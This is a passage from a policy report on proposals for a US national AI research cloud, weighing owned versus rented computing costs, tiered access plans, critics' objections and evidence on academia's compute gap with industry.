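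The proposal for a National Discovery Cloud left open who should run it. The government could pay institutions to build and operate their own cloud centres, or contract with commercial providers and give researchers access at little or no charge. A company could also manage a cloud at a publicly funded centre. Purpose-built centres would allow research on hardware and basic software, while commercial providers could offer the efficiencies gained from their billion-dollar investments. The proposal suggested that probably no single arrangement would suit everyone and that the country might need two or more.

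The choice also affects what happens when a project needs more computing than its leader expected. According to *Towards a Globally Distributed Open Cyberinfrastructure* (2024), a National Research Platform talk from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, "your career goals are delayed" on a locally owned machine, but "your career dies" in the cloud. The speaker presumably meant that a scientist on an owned machine waits in a queue, while one in the cloud runs out of money. The centre had experience of both, since it operated about 3,000 GPUs and also resold commercial cloud services on NSF's behalf.

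### Computing close to the data

In September 2021 the Computing Community Consortium sent the task force a joint comment with CRA-Industry, which represents computing researchers in companies, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Gropp helped write both this comment and the white paper. The comment contained more practical advice about where the machines should go.

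Research data is scattered among commercial clouds, national facilities and universities, so Bradley, Bliss and colleagues (2021), in *Response to Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan*, wanted NAIRR to have several sites, with enough computing near each large collection. Copying a million gigabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than nine days at full speed, whereas the program that analyses the data may take only seconds to send.

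They expected this to cause little trouble, because few single jobs would need all of the computing at once "in a tightly-coupled way", with the chips constantly exchanging results. Researchers with such jobs could apply to INCITE, a DOE programme that awards time on the department's largest supercomputers. Those would soon include exascale systems, which can perform at least a billion billion operations a second.

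The training estimates in the previous section support part of this, since the smaller model did not need a whole 4,000-GPU machine. But it did need its GPUs in one place, so several sites would work only if at least some of them were large.

The joint proposal would also send the biggest jobs to DOE, even though Gropp and his co-authors had complained in the white paper that only small communities could use DOE supercomputers. Unless DOE admitted more AI researchers, access for the largest academic training runs would remain as narrow as before.

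Bradley and colleagues recommended managing the scattered sites by copying XSEDE, an NSF-funded organisation that gave researchers a common way to apply for time on machines at different institutions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, XSEDE played a key role in reviewing proposals and allocating computing time contributed by companies, national laboratories and universities. It did not buy machines, which NSF funded through separate competitions. Bradley and colleagues wanted NAIRR to have regular, planned investment in hardware and software, with commitments lasting a decade.

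Their most distinctive proposal was to build AI research into places where people work. They wrote that existing datasets "can only provide a starting point" for many problems, because an AI system also has to learn from the effects of its own decisions. In an "AI-ready research hospital", researchers around the country would work with clinicians, probably remotely. An AI system would monitor patients and advise staff, and researchers would use new data on the patients' progress to improve it. The commenters also suggested a materials laboratory where AI runs the experiments, and a shared facility for developing robots that help people in assisted living.

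Extra GPUs would not replace a hospital like this. But the hospital would be a single, expensive facility, and someone would have to choose where to put it and which researchers could use it, so broad infrastructure can be as concentrated as a supercomputer. Bradley and colleagues gave no prices either.

When asked what NAIRR should prioritize, they listed open platforms and resources (such as datasets, software and test facilities) first, followed by interdisciplinary research, the future of work and the training of AI engineers. Computing power, Anthropic's first choice, was not one of the four headings.

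They were also much keener on commercial clouds than the white paper was. They wrote that government-funded alternatives could not rival commercial clouds and that trying to do so risked wasteful investment. But they wanted researchers to be able to move between providers, so that no single company could lock them in. Their enthusiasm may partly reflect CRA-Industry's involvement, but it shows that people who agreed on broad infrastructure could still disagree about who should own it.

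### Foster's talk and the climate version

The task force invited Foster to speak about the white paper at its third meeting, on 25 October 2021, as Wright reported in *Third National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force Meeting* (2021). His talk probably did not decide the main question. According to the White House's *Readout of the Third National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Meeting* (2021), the members agreed among themselves, before hearing from that day's outside experts, that NAIRR should have both high-end machines for large AI problems and widely distributed capacity for many users at once.

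NSF later used the name for a narrower programme, the National Discovery Cloud for Climate. NSF's *National Discovery Cloud for Climate Opportunities* described it as a pilot for a national system to support climate research and education from start to finish. NSF wanted training, professional networks, security, software to connect scattered data and computers, and better ways to publish and move climate data. These goals cover most of the white paper's list, but NSF did not cite the paper in its calls for proposals, so it is hard to say how much the paper influenced the programme beyond its name.

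Budget requests for the climate cloud were small but steady. Hill Heat's *The President’s Fiscal Year 2024 Funding Request* (2023) listed $30 million, and Hill Heat's *A Review of the President’s Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Request* (2024) listed the same amount for the following year. NSF's *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)* shows that the directorate also requested $30 million for the NAIRR pilot for 2025, matching the climate cloud request.

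NSF used the climate money to help fund proposals that researchers submitted to its existing programmes, rather than to build one system. It asked applicants to add "National Discovery Cloud for Climate" as a keyword. In one funded project, Vanderbilt University and its partners set out to build an open cloud platform for modelling glaciers, so that more scientists could run simulations that require high-performance computing. Another project, described in UMass Amherst's announcement *National Data Cloud for Climate (NDC-C) Project Recently Funded by NSF*, used weather radars around Dallas and Fort Worth. Its researchers wanted to find out how to connect several existing NSF test systems so that atmospheric scientists could use them together.

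In a dedicated call for proposals, *Supporting Computing & Networking Research for a National Discovery Cloud for Climate*, NSF asked systems researchers to study how separate computers, data stores and networks could work together, and how to move readings from field sensors to central machines and the cloud.

About 30 projects sent people to a National Discovery Cloud for Climate (NDC-C) workshop in San Diego in March 2024. QGreenland-Net's *National Discovery Cloud for Climate (NDC-C) workshop notes* (2024), by a participant from a Greenland data project, described a two-year pilot that would lay the foundations for a discovery cloud serving other sciences. Some participants imagined a system that scientists could operate by typing requests in plain English. Others discussed what a "disparate group of individually-funded projects" could achieve in the next six to 18 months.

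That September, NSF's *Research Coordination Network for the National Discovery Cloud for Climate (RCN-NDCC)* offered up to $500,000 a year for five years to an organisation that would bring the projects together by running meetings, student exchanges and a website. In 2021, Foster and colleagues had identified poor coordination as one of the main gaps, yet NSF funded the separate projects before seeking a coordinator.

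The argument over big machines also arose in climate science. NSF funded an international summit in Urbana, Illinois, in autumn 2024 to consider a special-purpose computing system for climate projection (Droegemeier, 2025, *Final Annual Project Report*). Climate scientists may need both very large machines, which detailed projections can require, and broader infrastructure that lets people find and open the results.

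In 2026, NSF funded a project closely similar to the original idea, the National Data Platform. *National Data Platform Receives NSF Category I Award* (Bruch, 2026) reports that a team led by the University of California San Diego received $24.5 million over five years. The platform will connect datasets, computing sites and AI services across the country, and give researchers a single portal and a catalogue of ready-made tools. Its pilot project had taken part in the climate workshop.

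The award is part of an $83 million programme for data infrastructure. In NSF's announcement, Brian Stone, who was performing the duties of director, said that American AI leadership depends "not only on advanced computing resources but also on the data infrastructure". Foster and colleagues had argued much the same five years earlier.

### The supporters' reply

Supporters of large machines can accept most of the white paper and still reject its priorities. They argue that without such machines, academics will remain shut out of the most influential work in AI, however good their datasets and courses are.

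The counterargument is that a large training run needs a practical minimum of computing power, whereas a dataset or an online service can be useful when small and improve as funding grows. On 100 GPUs, the larger model from the previous section would take nearly three years to train, by which time it would be obsolete. If the government divides its money evenly among six capabilities, it may end up with no machine big enough to train such a model in time.

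NSF made a similar distinction in its 2025 budget request, which reserved one category for very large systems that enable research "not otherwise possible" and another for varied systems that serve hundreds to thousands of investigators. Even Foster's road-trip comparison can be used to argue the opposite, because on his slide he credited the expedition, not the motorist, with "much discovery".

The reply is persuasive for scientists who study how large models learn, since they have to train some. It is much less persuasive for a glacier researcher who lacks measurements, or for a college that has nobody to teach the subject. It also assumes that the most influential work is training very large AI models. Foster and colleagues were thinking of all research, including new drugs, materials and aircraft, where the obstacle may be something other than GPUs.

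Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021) disclosed that Stanford had lobbied for the resource. On the other side, Foster's university operated Globus, one of the white paper's model services, and Hill worked for a company that rents out cloud computing.

By 2022 the official plan allowed for both approaches. The NAIRR Task Force's *NAIRR TF Interim Report* (2022) repeated the law's broad list of services without dividing the money among them, so supporters of large machines could agree to the list as easily as Foster could.

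## Tiered access, rented computing and objections to any research cloud

The research cloud's first backers produced a plan that fits neither side of this dispute. Stanford HAI published the blueprint in October 2021, after a Stanford Law School class and its teachers had worked on it for about six months. It would give most researchers a modest amount of computing without making them compete for it. Other groups wanted the government to extend existing programmes, to put data or access to finished models first, or to drop the research cloud altogether.

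### Stanford's two tiers

The blueprint combined four things:

- A base level of computing for every principal investigator at an American college or university. Principal investigators are the academics, mostly faculty, whom a university allows to lead research projects. They could work in any field, and their students would get access through them.
- Competitive grants for researchers who needed more.
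- Government data on the same system. Researchers could use public datasets straight away and apply, project by project, for more sensitive ones.
- Rented cloud time at first, along with a publicly owned pilot to find out whether the government could offer a similar service itself.

The base level would save much paperwork. NSF needs nearly 240,000 reviews a year to judge its grant applications, and Stanford HAI did not want every small request for computing to need a similar review. Stanford HAI also considered giving each university a block of computing to share out, but the national managers would have had little control over who used it.

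Compute Canada, which ran Canada's shared academic machines, already offered access in two tiers. Any principal investigator could use the machines without a competition, though those jobs had no priority in the queue. Researchers who wanted more time, or priority, entered an annual competition. In 2021 it drew 651 applications, which 80 volunteer reviewers and the organisation's technical staff took five months to review. About 15% of principal investigators received larger awards, and Compute Canada found that many research groups could manage with the default access. But the tiers did not add capacity, and Canada could still meet only a fraction of the demand for GPUs.

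Stanford HAI did not say how large the base level should be and called for a study of demand. The blueprint's figures imply that American academic researchers included roughly 140,000 full-time faculty in 2013. If all of them shared the 4,000-GPU machine imagined earlier equally, each would get about 250 GPU-hours a year, or 31 hours on an eight-GPU server. If only one in ten used it, each would get 13 days on the same server. Thirteen days is enough to adapt a small existing model, but far too little to train either of the models in the earlier table.

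*RFI Response National AI Research Resource* (2021), from the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, describes two ways to read a promise to serve as many researchers as possible, each of which puts different people first. Managers could try to minimise the number of researchers who fall below some minimum, starting with those who are only just short because they need the least help to reach it. Or they could start with the researchers who have least, give them all they need, and move on to others until the hours run out. Colleges with nothing would do much better under the second rule, but the money would probably reach fewer people.

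### Did the advocates want big machines for a few?

Most users of the blueprint's research cloud would never have needed a large AI supercomputer, and Stanford HAI wrote that not all academic AI research requires large-scale computing. The blueprint therefore does not fit Foster and colleagues' description of the cloud's backers as advocates of such machines.

This position predated Foster's criticism. Early in 2021, months before the white paper on the National Discovery Cloud, John Etchemendy told *Science* that building something like a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake". Cloud companies were spending heavily to stay up to date, and he expected a public facility to fall behind quickly. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that opposed the whole project, quoted the remark as evidence that the money would go to cloud companies.

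But the blueprint's description of the problem gives Foster's reading some support. Stanford HAI compared the estimated $25 million cost of training AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, with the $90 million annual budget of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. It also cited an OpenAI list of 15 well-known advances between 2012 and 2018. Companies had made 11 of them, including all eight from 2015 onwards.

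A few hundred GPU-hours each would not have put academics back into that race. Only the competitive tier could have, and the blueprint, unlike Anthropic's plan, did not reserve any money for very large projects. Stanford HAI had identified a shortage of very large runs but designed a service mainly for researchers who needed less computing.

Stanford HAI acknowledged that the cloud would let more researchers build and audit AI systems but would leave power in the technology industry concentrated. The plan would not stop all unethical uses of AI or require companies to have their systems checked for fairness. Stanford HAI thought antitrust law and the certification of algorithms deserved separate proposals.

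### Owning or renting

The plan to rent first and perhaps build later depended on Stanford HAI's estimates of what each option would cost over five years. It put the cost of building DOE's Summit supercomputer, which had 27,648 Nvidia V100 GPUs, at about $192 million. Renting the same number of GPUs from Amazon Web Services (AWS) would have cost about 7.5 times as much, or $1.4 billion, if they were in constant use, and 2.8 times as much if use rose and fell each day.

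The difference between those two results comes from utilisation. An owner pays for every hour, including the hours when nobody uses the machine. A renter can stop paying. Suppose an owned machine costs *c* dollars for each GPU-hour it could provide, a cloud company charges *p* dollars for each GPU-hour used, and researchers use a fraction *u* of the available hours. For each available hour, owning costs *c* and renting costs *u* × *p*, so owning is cheaper when

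*u* > *c* ÷ *p*

Summit could provide 1.2 billion GPU-hours in five years, at about 16 cents each. A GPU-hour on AWS cost about $1.19. At those prices, owning the machine would be cheaper if researchers kept it busy more than about 13% of the time, or about three hours a day.

The comparison with fluctuating use suggests an even lower break-even point. It assumed full use for 8.4 hours a day, five days a week, which is 25% of the time. If the hourly price had stayed the same, renting would have cost 1.9 times as much as owning, but the comparison put it at 2.8 times. Presumably AWS charges more per hour to customers who don't commit to constant use. At that higher price, the break-even point falls to about 9%.

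These figures understate the cost of owning, because the $192 million covers construction, engineering, maintenance and interest but probably not all the other running costs, such as electricity and staff. The blueprint reported that the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which houses Summit, had requested $225 million to operate all its systems in 2021. If Summit accounted for a fifth of that, five years of operation would add $225 million to the cost of owning it. AWS would then cost about 3.5 times as much as owning, and the break-even would rise to 29%.

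Stanford HAI also assumed a discount of only 10%, which one major university had negotiated. A federal buyer might negotiate a larger one, but it would have needed 88% off the list price to match Summit's cost. In other respects the comparison favoured the cloud, because it mostly left out storage, for which Compute Canada found commercial prices 40 times its own costs, and the extra charges that government security rules often bring.

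Studies of university machines point the same way, with a wide spread:

| Owner | Cost of renting, compared with owning |
|---|---|
| Indiana University | 2.5 times |
| Purdue University | 2.7 to 5.5 times, depending on the cloud company |
| Compute Canada | 4 to 10 times |
| Virginia Tech | 8.8 times |

This is partly because commercial customers pay to have machines available the moment they want them, while researchers can usually wait in a queue. Compute Canada accepted lower availability and got more computing for its money.

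### The same sum at 2026 prices

The gap has narrowed for Nvidia's H100, a newer chip than Summit's. GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) put the price of an eight-GPU server at $200,000 to $320,000. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) put a single card at $25,000 to $35,000 without a server, so the upper end of GMI Cloud's range looks like the safer estimate. At $320,000 per server, each GPU costs $40,000, or 91 cents per available hour over five years.

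Rental prices vary much more. In October 2026, an index of actual rentals from specialist GPU companies stood at $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An October 2026 update to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) listed AWS's price as $5.97 for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance. A year earlier, one-year contracts had fallen as low as $1.70, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

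The right-hand column below makes the deliberately cautious guess that the network, storage, building, electricity and staff together cost as much as the servers.

| Rental price per H100-hour | Break-even utilisation, servers only | Break-even utilisation, with other costs |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contracts, October 2025) | 54% | Owning never pays |
| $2.74 (actual rentals, October 2026) | 33% | 67% |
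| $3.53 (median advertised price, October 2026) | 26% | 52% |
| $5.97 (AWS, October 2026) | 15% | 31% |

The comparison with AWS, the closest match to Stanford's, has changed little. Renting there costs 6.5 times as much as the servers alone. The cheaper specialist companies make a bigger difference. At a rental price of $2.74 an hour, a public machine has to be busy about two-thirds of the time to justify its full cost. Counting only the servers, it has to be busy 33% of the time if the chips are worth running for five years, and 56% if they are worth running for only three.

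A resource built in late 2026 would probably use newer chips. The implied rental price of Nvidia's B200 was $9.52 an hour at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Russell Wald, who co-wrote the blueprint, later cited the sevenfold saving in Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure National AI Research Resource*. He accepted that a national resource might have to rely on cloud companies at first, but wanted it to move towards federal machines. That move still makes sense if the machines are kept busy, but a sevenfold saving is too much to promise. Renting at $2.74 an hour costs 1.5 times as much as owning a machine in constant use, with running costs included.

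Renters also face price increases and shortages that an average price does not show. SemiAnalysis found that the price of one-year contracts rose from $1.70 to $2.35 per GPU-hour between October 2025 and March 2026. A fixed grant of $1 million would have bought 588,000 GPU-hours at the lower price and 426,000 at the higher one. Many researchers could not have spent the grant at all, since half the companies SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100-generation GPUs had sold out.

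Owners avoid those price rises but have to wait for their machines. GMI Cloud gave delivery times of six to 12 months for H100s, and Stanford HAI expected a new public supercomputer to take about two years, plus the time to choose a contractor.

### What the costs imply for large and small users

The break-even point depends on how busy a machine is, not on its size. A team that trains the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier table once a year would need 58,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $159,000 to rent at $2.74 an hour. Buying 1,000 GPUs would cost $40 million, and they would sit idle for 99% of the year. To break even at two-thirds use, a machine of that size would have to run about 100 such jobs a year, one after another. That is more work than any single team has, though a whole country's researchers might have enough between them.

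Likewise, a small laboratory that uses its own server a quarter of the time would usually do better to rent. Four such laboratories could keep one server busy nearly all the time if they were willing to take turns. A well-used public cluster of separate eight-GPU servers could therefore save as much as a supercomputer, and the government would not have to pay for a fast network to connect them. Cost is a reason to share ownership, but not to prefer one large machine to many smaller ones.

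Sharing could also make better use of the computers universities already own. In its *RFI Response* (2021), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) backed an idea from Vince Kellen, a leader of CloudBank. Universities would list idle time on their machines in a single marketplace, and researchers elsewhere would lease it. Nobody knew how much idle time there was, but if there was a lot, the government could get more computing for small jobs without buying more chips.

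### Would the money strengthen the largest companies?

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society told the task force that no publicly owned alternative could be ready in the short or medium term. The government would have to license its "shared" infrastructure from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and a few others, and so pay the companies whose dominance it hoped to reduce. Those companies supply both the chips and the software researchers use, so a generation of academics would learn to depend on their tools, making the companies even harder to regulate.

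The two institutes also thought the project defined AI research too narrowly. Law, anthropology and history had all produced important work on how AI affects people, as had community organisations, and most of it needed no large computers. They asked where else hundreds of millions of dollars could do more good, and suggested:

- scholarships for underrepresented students and for research that combines technical and social questions;
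- fellowships to put such researchers in federal agencies;
- public forums in which the communities most harmed by AI could influence how it is designed and used.

Four of the blueprint's writers responded in *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, published in The Hill. They wrote "We're already there" about the danger that AI research might become concentrated in private companies. They argued that without a research cloud, even fewer outsiders would be able to build or audit AI systems.

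That is a good reply to anyone who wants the government to do nothing, but the two institutes had proposed other ways to spend the money. Stanford HAI had also conceded in its blueprint that the cloud would not shift the concentration of power. The institute disclosed financial and cloud support from likely suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM and Microsoft, but its call for a publicly owned pilot went against those companies' interests.

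A public machine would reduce dependence on cloud companies but not eliminate it. As Stanford HAI pointed out, the government would still have to buy the hardware from a few large firms.

The prediction has proved partly right. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes how the pilot programme that followed combined government supercomputers with cloud credits donated by companies, so the claim that everything would come from large technology companies was too strong. But Sarah Myers West, who had signed the 2021 comment for AI Now, said in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program* (2024) that the companies' offers often came with "some strings attached". Companies could specify which researchers, or which kinds of research, they were willing to support.

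### Are private clouds enough?

Free-market critics objected to the government's part in the plan and, according to The Hill, wanted researchers to get cloud credits exclusively from private companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *The government has no business in AI* that government cannot keep pace with technology companies. It cited the billions of dollars the tax authorities needed to update old computer systems. The institute was objecting to government-run AI that would compete with products such as OpenAI's. A research cloud is different, but the worry about speed applies to both.

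Some people who build AI systems have a related complaint. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) wrote that most position papers on the government's role come from the government's perspective and often contain ideas that are six months out of date, a very long time in the industry.

The government's record in supercomputing is better than the tax example suggests. Summit was the world's most powerful supercomputer from 2018 to 2020. IBM built it under a DOE contract, so the government didn't have to match the industry's engineering expertise itself.

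Private clouds may also be good suppliers, but someone still has to pay for the computing. Nagar and Eaves made the standard public-goods argument that once a scientist publishes a discovery, everybody can use it, so the university that paid for the work captures little of the value. The university therefore cannot compete for chips with a company that expects to sell its results. The government can close that gap with either cloud credits or its own machines. Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, by a writer sceptical of heavy regulation, listed publicly accessible research infrastructure among the things that government should build.

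Stanford HAI's best example of a public return is the US Geological Survey's decision to make its satellite images free. Until 2008 the agency charged about $600 per image. Once the images were free, researchers used them to study global warming, poverty and urban sprawl, with estimated benefits of $3 billion to $4 billion a year. In its blueprint, Stanford HAI added that the images were especially valuable when combined with high-performance computing, so the example supports funding both free data and computing.

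### Data before computing

CSET warned that, without new datasets, researchers with plenty of computing would keep searching "well-trodden data sources" for new insights. It prioritized preparing government data over providing computing for academics.

Preparing data is slow, skilled work. CSET's list of tasks included finding and acquiring the data, converting it to a consistent format, linking it with other datasets, checking it, documenting it and keeping it up to date. If two agencies use different codes for the same factory, for example, somebody has to match them before a researcher can combine pollution records with employment figures. CSET wanted teams of data specialists with the authority to work across agencies, because the agencies had few incentives to share data and too few staff to prepare it.

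Stanford HAI agreed about the incentives and proposed letting agencies that contributed valuable data use the national computing resource in return. It also argued that data and computing depend on each other. Agencies often refuse to release sensitive records because researchers have no secure place to analyse them, and a research cloud could provide one.

The Privacy Act of 1974 makes it difficult to share government data through a research cloud, because it deliberately keeps the government from gathering its records in a central store. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society wanted the whole project to pause until someone had shown how to share government data safely, and warned that even anonymised records raise privacy concerns. Their objection is serious for tax or veterans' health records, but much weaker for satellite images or weather readings, which Stanford HAI wanted to start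 with.

### Students, start-ups and existing programmes

CSET also thought the government should build on CloudBank, NSF's existing service for buying cloud time, instead of creating another organisation to do the same job. CloudBank then served only 150 principal investigators. CSET wanted to give every undergraduate and graduate student an account with a basic computing budget, which universities or scholarships could top up. Faculty would co-sign for their students, partly to prevent cryptocurrency mining.

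CSET's priorities were unusual. It put entrepreneurs first because they need computing and data to produce something investors will back, and because new companies could challenge the dominant ones. Government data came second. CSET left academics off the list because it expected those with research funds to buy time easily on the same platform.

Stanford HAI (2022) opposed opening the resource to companies at launch. The country had 31.7 million small businesses, and the managers would have had to decide which of them qualified while still setting up the service.

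CSET wanted a few doctoral-level researchers to have as much computing as the largest private training runs used. It expected this to cost "as much as several million dollars". That was reasonable given Clark's estimate for 2020, but GPT-4 cost more than $100 million two years after CSET wrote. Its plan for students holds up better, because small accounts don't need to match the largest training runs.

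The Center for Data Innovation also put modest users first, arguing that this "long tail" makes up most AI researchers and produces a significant portion of the field's advances. But it did not think that computing would help everywhere. Utah and South Dakota both had little supercomputing, but Utah had a leading institute for scientific computing, so new machines would probably lead to more research there. South Dakota had no research centre of that standard in any field, and the think tank suggested that its institutions might first have to raise their research funding, seek industry partners or show that the machines would help train underrepresented groups.

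### Access to trained models

Heim and Anderljung (2022), two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argued that academics would increasingly need access to large models that others had already trained, a need distinct from chips or data. Their June 2022 *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* recommended a public platform to provide it. Researchers would use the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, while the models stayed on their owners' computers.

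Studying an existing model can cost far less than training one. Heim and Anderljung estimated that training PaLM, a Google language model, cost $9 million to $23 million, and that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 needed less than $100 of computing. For the study, they assumed 10,000 questions and 10,000 answers of about 20 tokens each, a total of 400,000 tokens. At OpenAI's price of 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, that came to $24.

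They also forecast that companies would become less willing to let outsiders download their models, both for commercial reasons and to prevent misuse. Researchers would then have to use APIs or do without. The proposed platform would let researchers spend their computing allocation on any model, including company-hosted ones. It would also let them adapt models and study their inner workings, while the platform's managers watched for misuse.

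This would suit anyone who wants to test how a finished model behaves, but not a researcher who needs to change the training data and train the model again. Companies might also refuse to join, and Heim and Anderljung thought getting their cooperation would be the hardest part. They suggested paying companies, protecting their secrets with strong security, and reminding them that the public is more likely to trust claims that outsiders have checked.

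They wanted separate tiers for researchers who trained models. The more computing a project received, the more closely the managers would examine its risks, because models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. Stanford HAI had proposed something similar. Researchers requesting more than the base level would submit an ethical impact statement, and complaints about other projects would be investigated afterwards. The Center for Data Innovation opposed extra ethics rules just for AI and thought NSF should first enforce its existing rules. In a 2017 review, NSF's inspector general found that 30% of the research institutions reviewed had no formal plan for training researchers in responsible conduct when its office first contacted them.

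The forecast about downloads has turned out half right. The strongest closed models are still available only through their owners' services, but anyone can download many capable models, including most of the leading Chinese releases. Other companies can therefore host these models and compete on price. In November 2026, *CloudGPU API Pricing* (2026) listed one host offering OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b for 13.5 cents per million input tokens and 54 cents per million output tokens. At those prices, the $24 bias study would cost about 14 cents.

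Researchers therefore hardly need a public platform to send questions to open models. But cheap access to closed models does not let researchers examine the models' internals, and the owners can still decide which studies to allow.

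## Whether computing power is what academic AI research lacks

Anyone deciding what a research cloud should fund needs to know what academic researchers are short of. Arguments about this often merge three claims:

- Academics have less computing power than companies.
- More computing power would change what they study.
- More computing power would make their work more valuable.

There is strong evidence that academics have less computing power than industry researchers, and reasonable evidence that this affects which topics they study. There is little evidence on whether more computing power would improve their work.

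### How far academics trail companies

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable AI models. It counted a model as large if it ranked in the top quarter by compute among models of its time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, companies working alone built 81%. The paper excluded models that were notable only because many people used them, which removed one bias towards industry.

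The trend has continued. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none from academia.

The gap is smaller in everyday research. In 2021, teams with industry members at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams'. But only about 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. Data for such comparisons is thin, since Besiroglu and colleagues could work out the training compute for only 109 models from a sample of 519 papers.

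*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed academics about the computing power they could use for a single project. Typical respondents had between one and eight GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. The survey had only 50 respondents, from 35 institutions in several countries. The researchers recruited them by word of mouth and social media, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

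Some American universities now own much bigger machines. UT Austin (2025) announced that it had passed 5,000 GPUs, with more than 1,000 reserved for work that needs hundreds at once. The Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* lists 1,144 GPUs in that Harvard cluster, and the Texas A&M System spent $45 million on a machine with 760. A team with sole use of any of these could train the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier table in a few days. At the other extreme, a professor at a liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the whole institution had four gaming GPUs in one desktop computer.

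Even well-equipped universities are falling further behind national laboratories and industry in computing power. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimated that capacity was growing by about 18% a year at leading universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. Over five years, those rates would multiply capacity by 2.3, 6 and 18. The survey left out small clusters, so it doesn't cover the colleges with the least computing power.

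### Did expensive computing push universities out?

The best-known argument that academic AI research lacked computing power came out a year after Stanford's first call for a research cloud. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. Their natural experiment was the surprise victory in 2012 of a program trained on GPUs in ImageNet, a contest to identify objects in photographs. AI researchers then rushed to adopt the program's method, deep learning.

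Ahmed and Wahed estimated what publication trends at AI conferences would have been without deep learning by combining trends from conferences in fields it had barely affected, such as software engineering. They treated the difference between the estimated and actual trends after 2012 as the effect of deep learning.

| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Largest technology companies | +44 |
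| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

Ahmed and Wahed concluded that governments might have to provide a national research cloud. Their method works well for showing that deep learning changed who published, but it cannot separate the effect of compute from other causes. Deep learning also made trained researchers and large private datasets more valuable, and companies hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Ahmed and Wahed compared the wording of papers to show that compute played a part, but companies with many GPUs also had plenty of money and data.

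The gains at top universities are hard to explain by compute alone. Ahmed and Wahed wrote that elite and mid-ranking universities both lacked compute, yet elite universities published far more and mid-ranking ones published less. They suggested that elite universities worked with companies, exchanging scientific talent for computing and data. If so, a lower-ranked university might need better-known researchers as well as GPUs to catch up.

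### Would more compute change what academics study?

Besiroglu and colleagues found that academics had moved away from topics that need a lot of computing power. They counted words such as "GPU", "large-scale" and "billion" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers in 25 areas of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in these words in an area was associated with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers written only by academics. In language modelling, the fall was 2.8%. The word list is a crude measure because it includes "memory", "days" and "costs", which can appear in papers that used very little computing power.

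Many researchers turned to models that companies had already trained. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying it or related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. This may be a sensible division of labour, but it lets companies influence academic research by choosing which models to release.

A shortage of computing power can also delay the correction of mistakes. Researchers at first credited the success of CLIP, a model that links images with text, largely to its mathematical training objective. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, it was three years before controlled experiments showed that this explanation was exaggerated. In the meantime, other researchers may have concentrated on the wrong part of the design. If more academic teams had been able to train such models, they might have found the error sooner.

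Most current research doesn't involve training from scratch. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt for many tasks. Only 13% of the papers focused on pre-training, the initial and usually most expensive stage of building a model, while 36% adapted existing models and 49% studied how to run them. The pre-training papers were the only group that used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

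These shares can't show how many researchers would train models if they could. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 17% of the academics they surveyed were already pre-training models with fewer than a billion parameters, and inferred from the low satisfaction scores that most respondents wanted to run more expensive experiments.

### How much academics can already train

Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long it would take to reproduce well-known models on academic hardware. They tested nearly 3,000 combinations of models, chips and software settings. For Pythia, a family of open language models built for research, the fastest settings gave these times:

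| Pythia model | Four A100 GPUs | Eight A100 GPUs | Eight H100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 12 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| 1 billion parameters | 18 days | 9 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 71 days | 35 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 170 days | 77 days | 32 days |

With ordinary software settings, training the 1-billion-parameter model on four A100s would have taken 41 days. Improved settings cut that to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, compared with the 192 GPU-days the original developers used (64 GPUs for three days). Much of the gain came from saving memory, which let each GPU process more examples at once. A department that hires someone who knows these techniques could therefore more than double the training it does on its existing GPUs.

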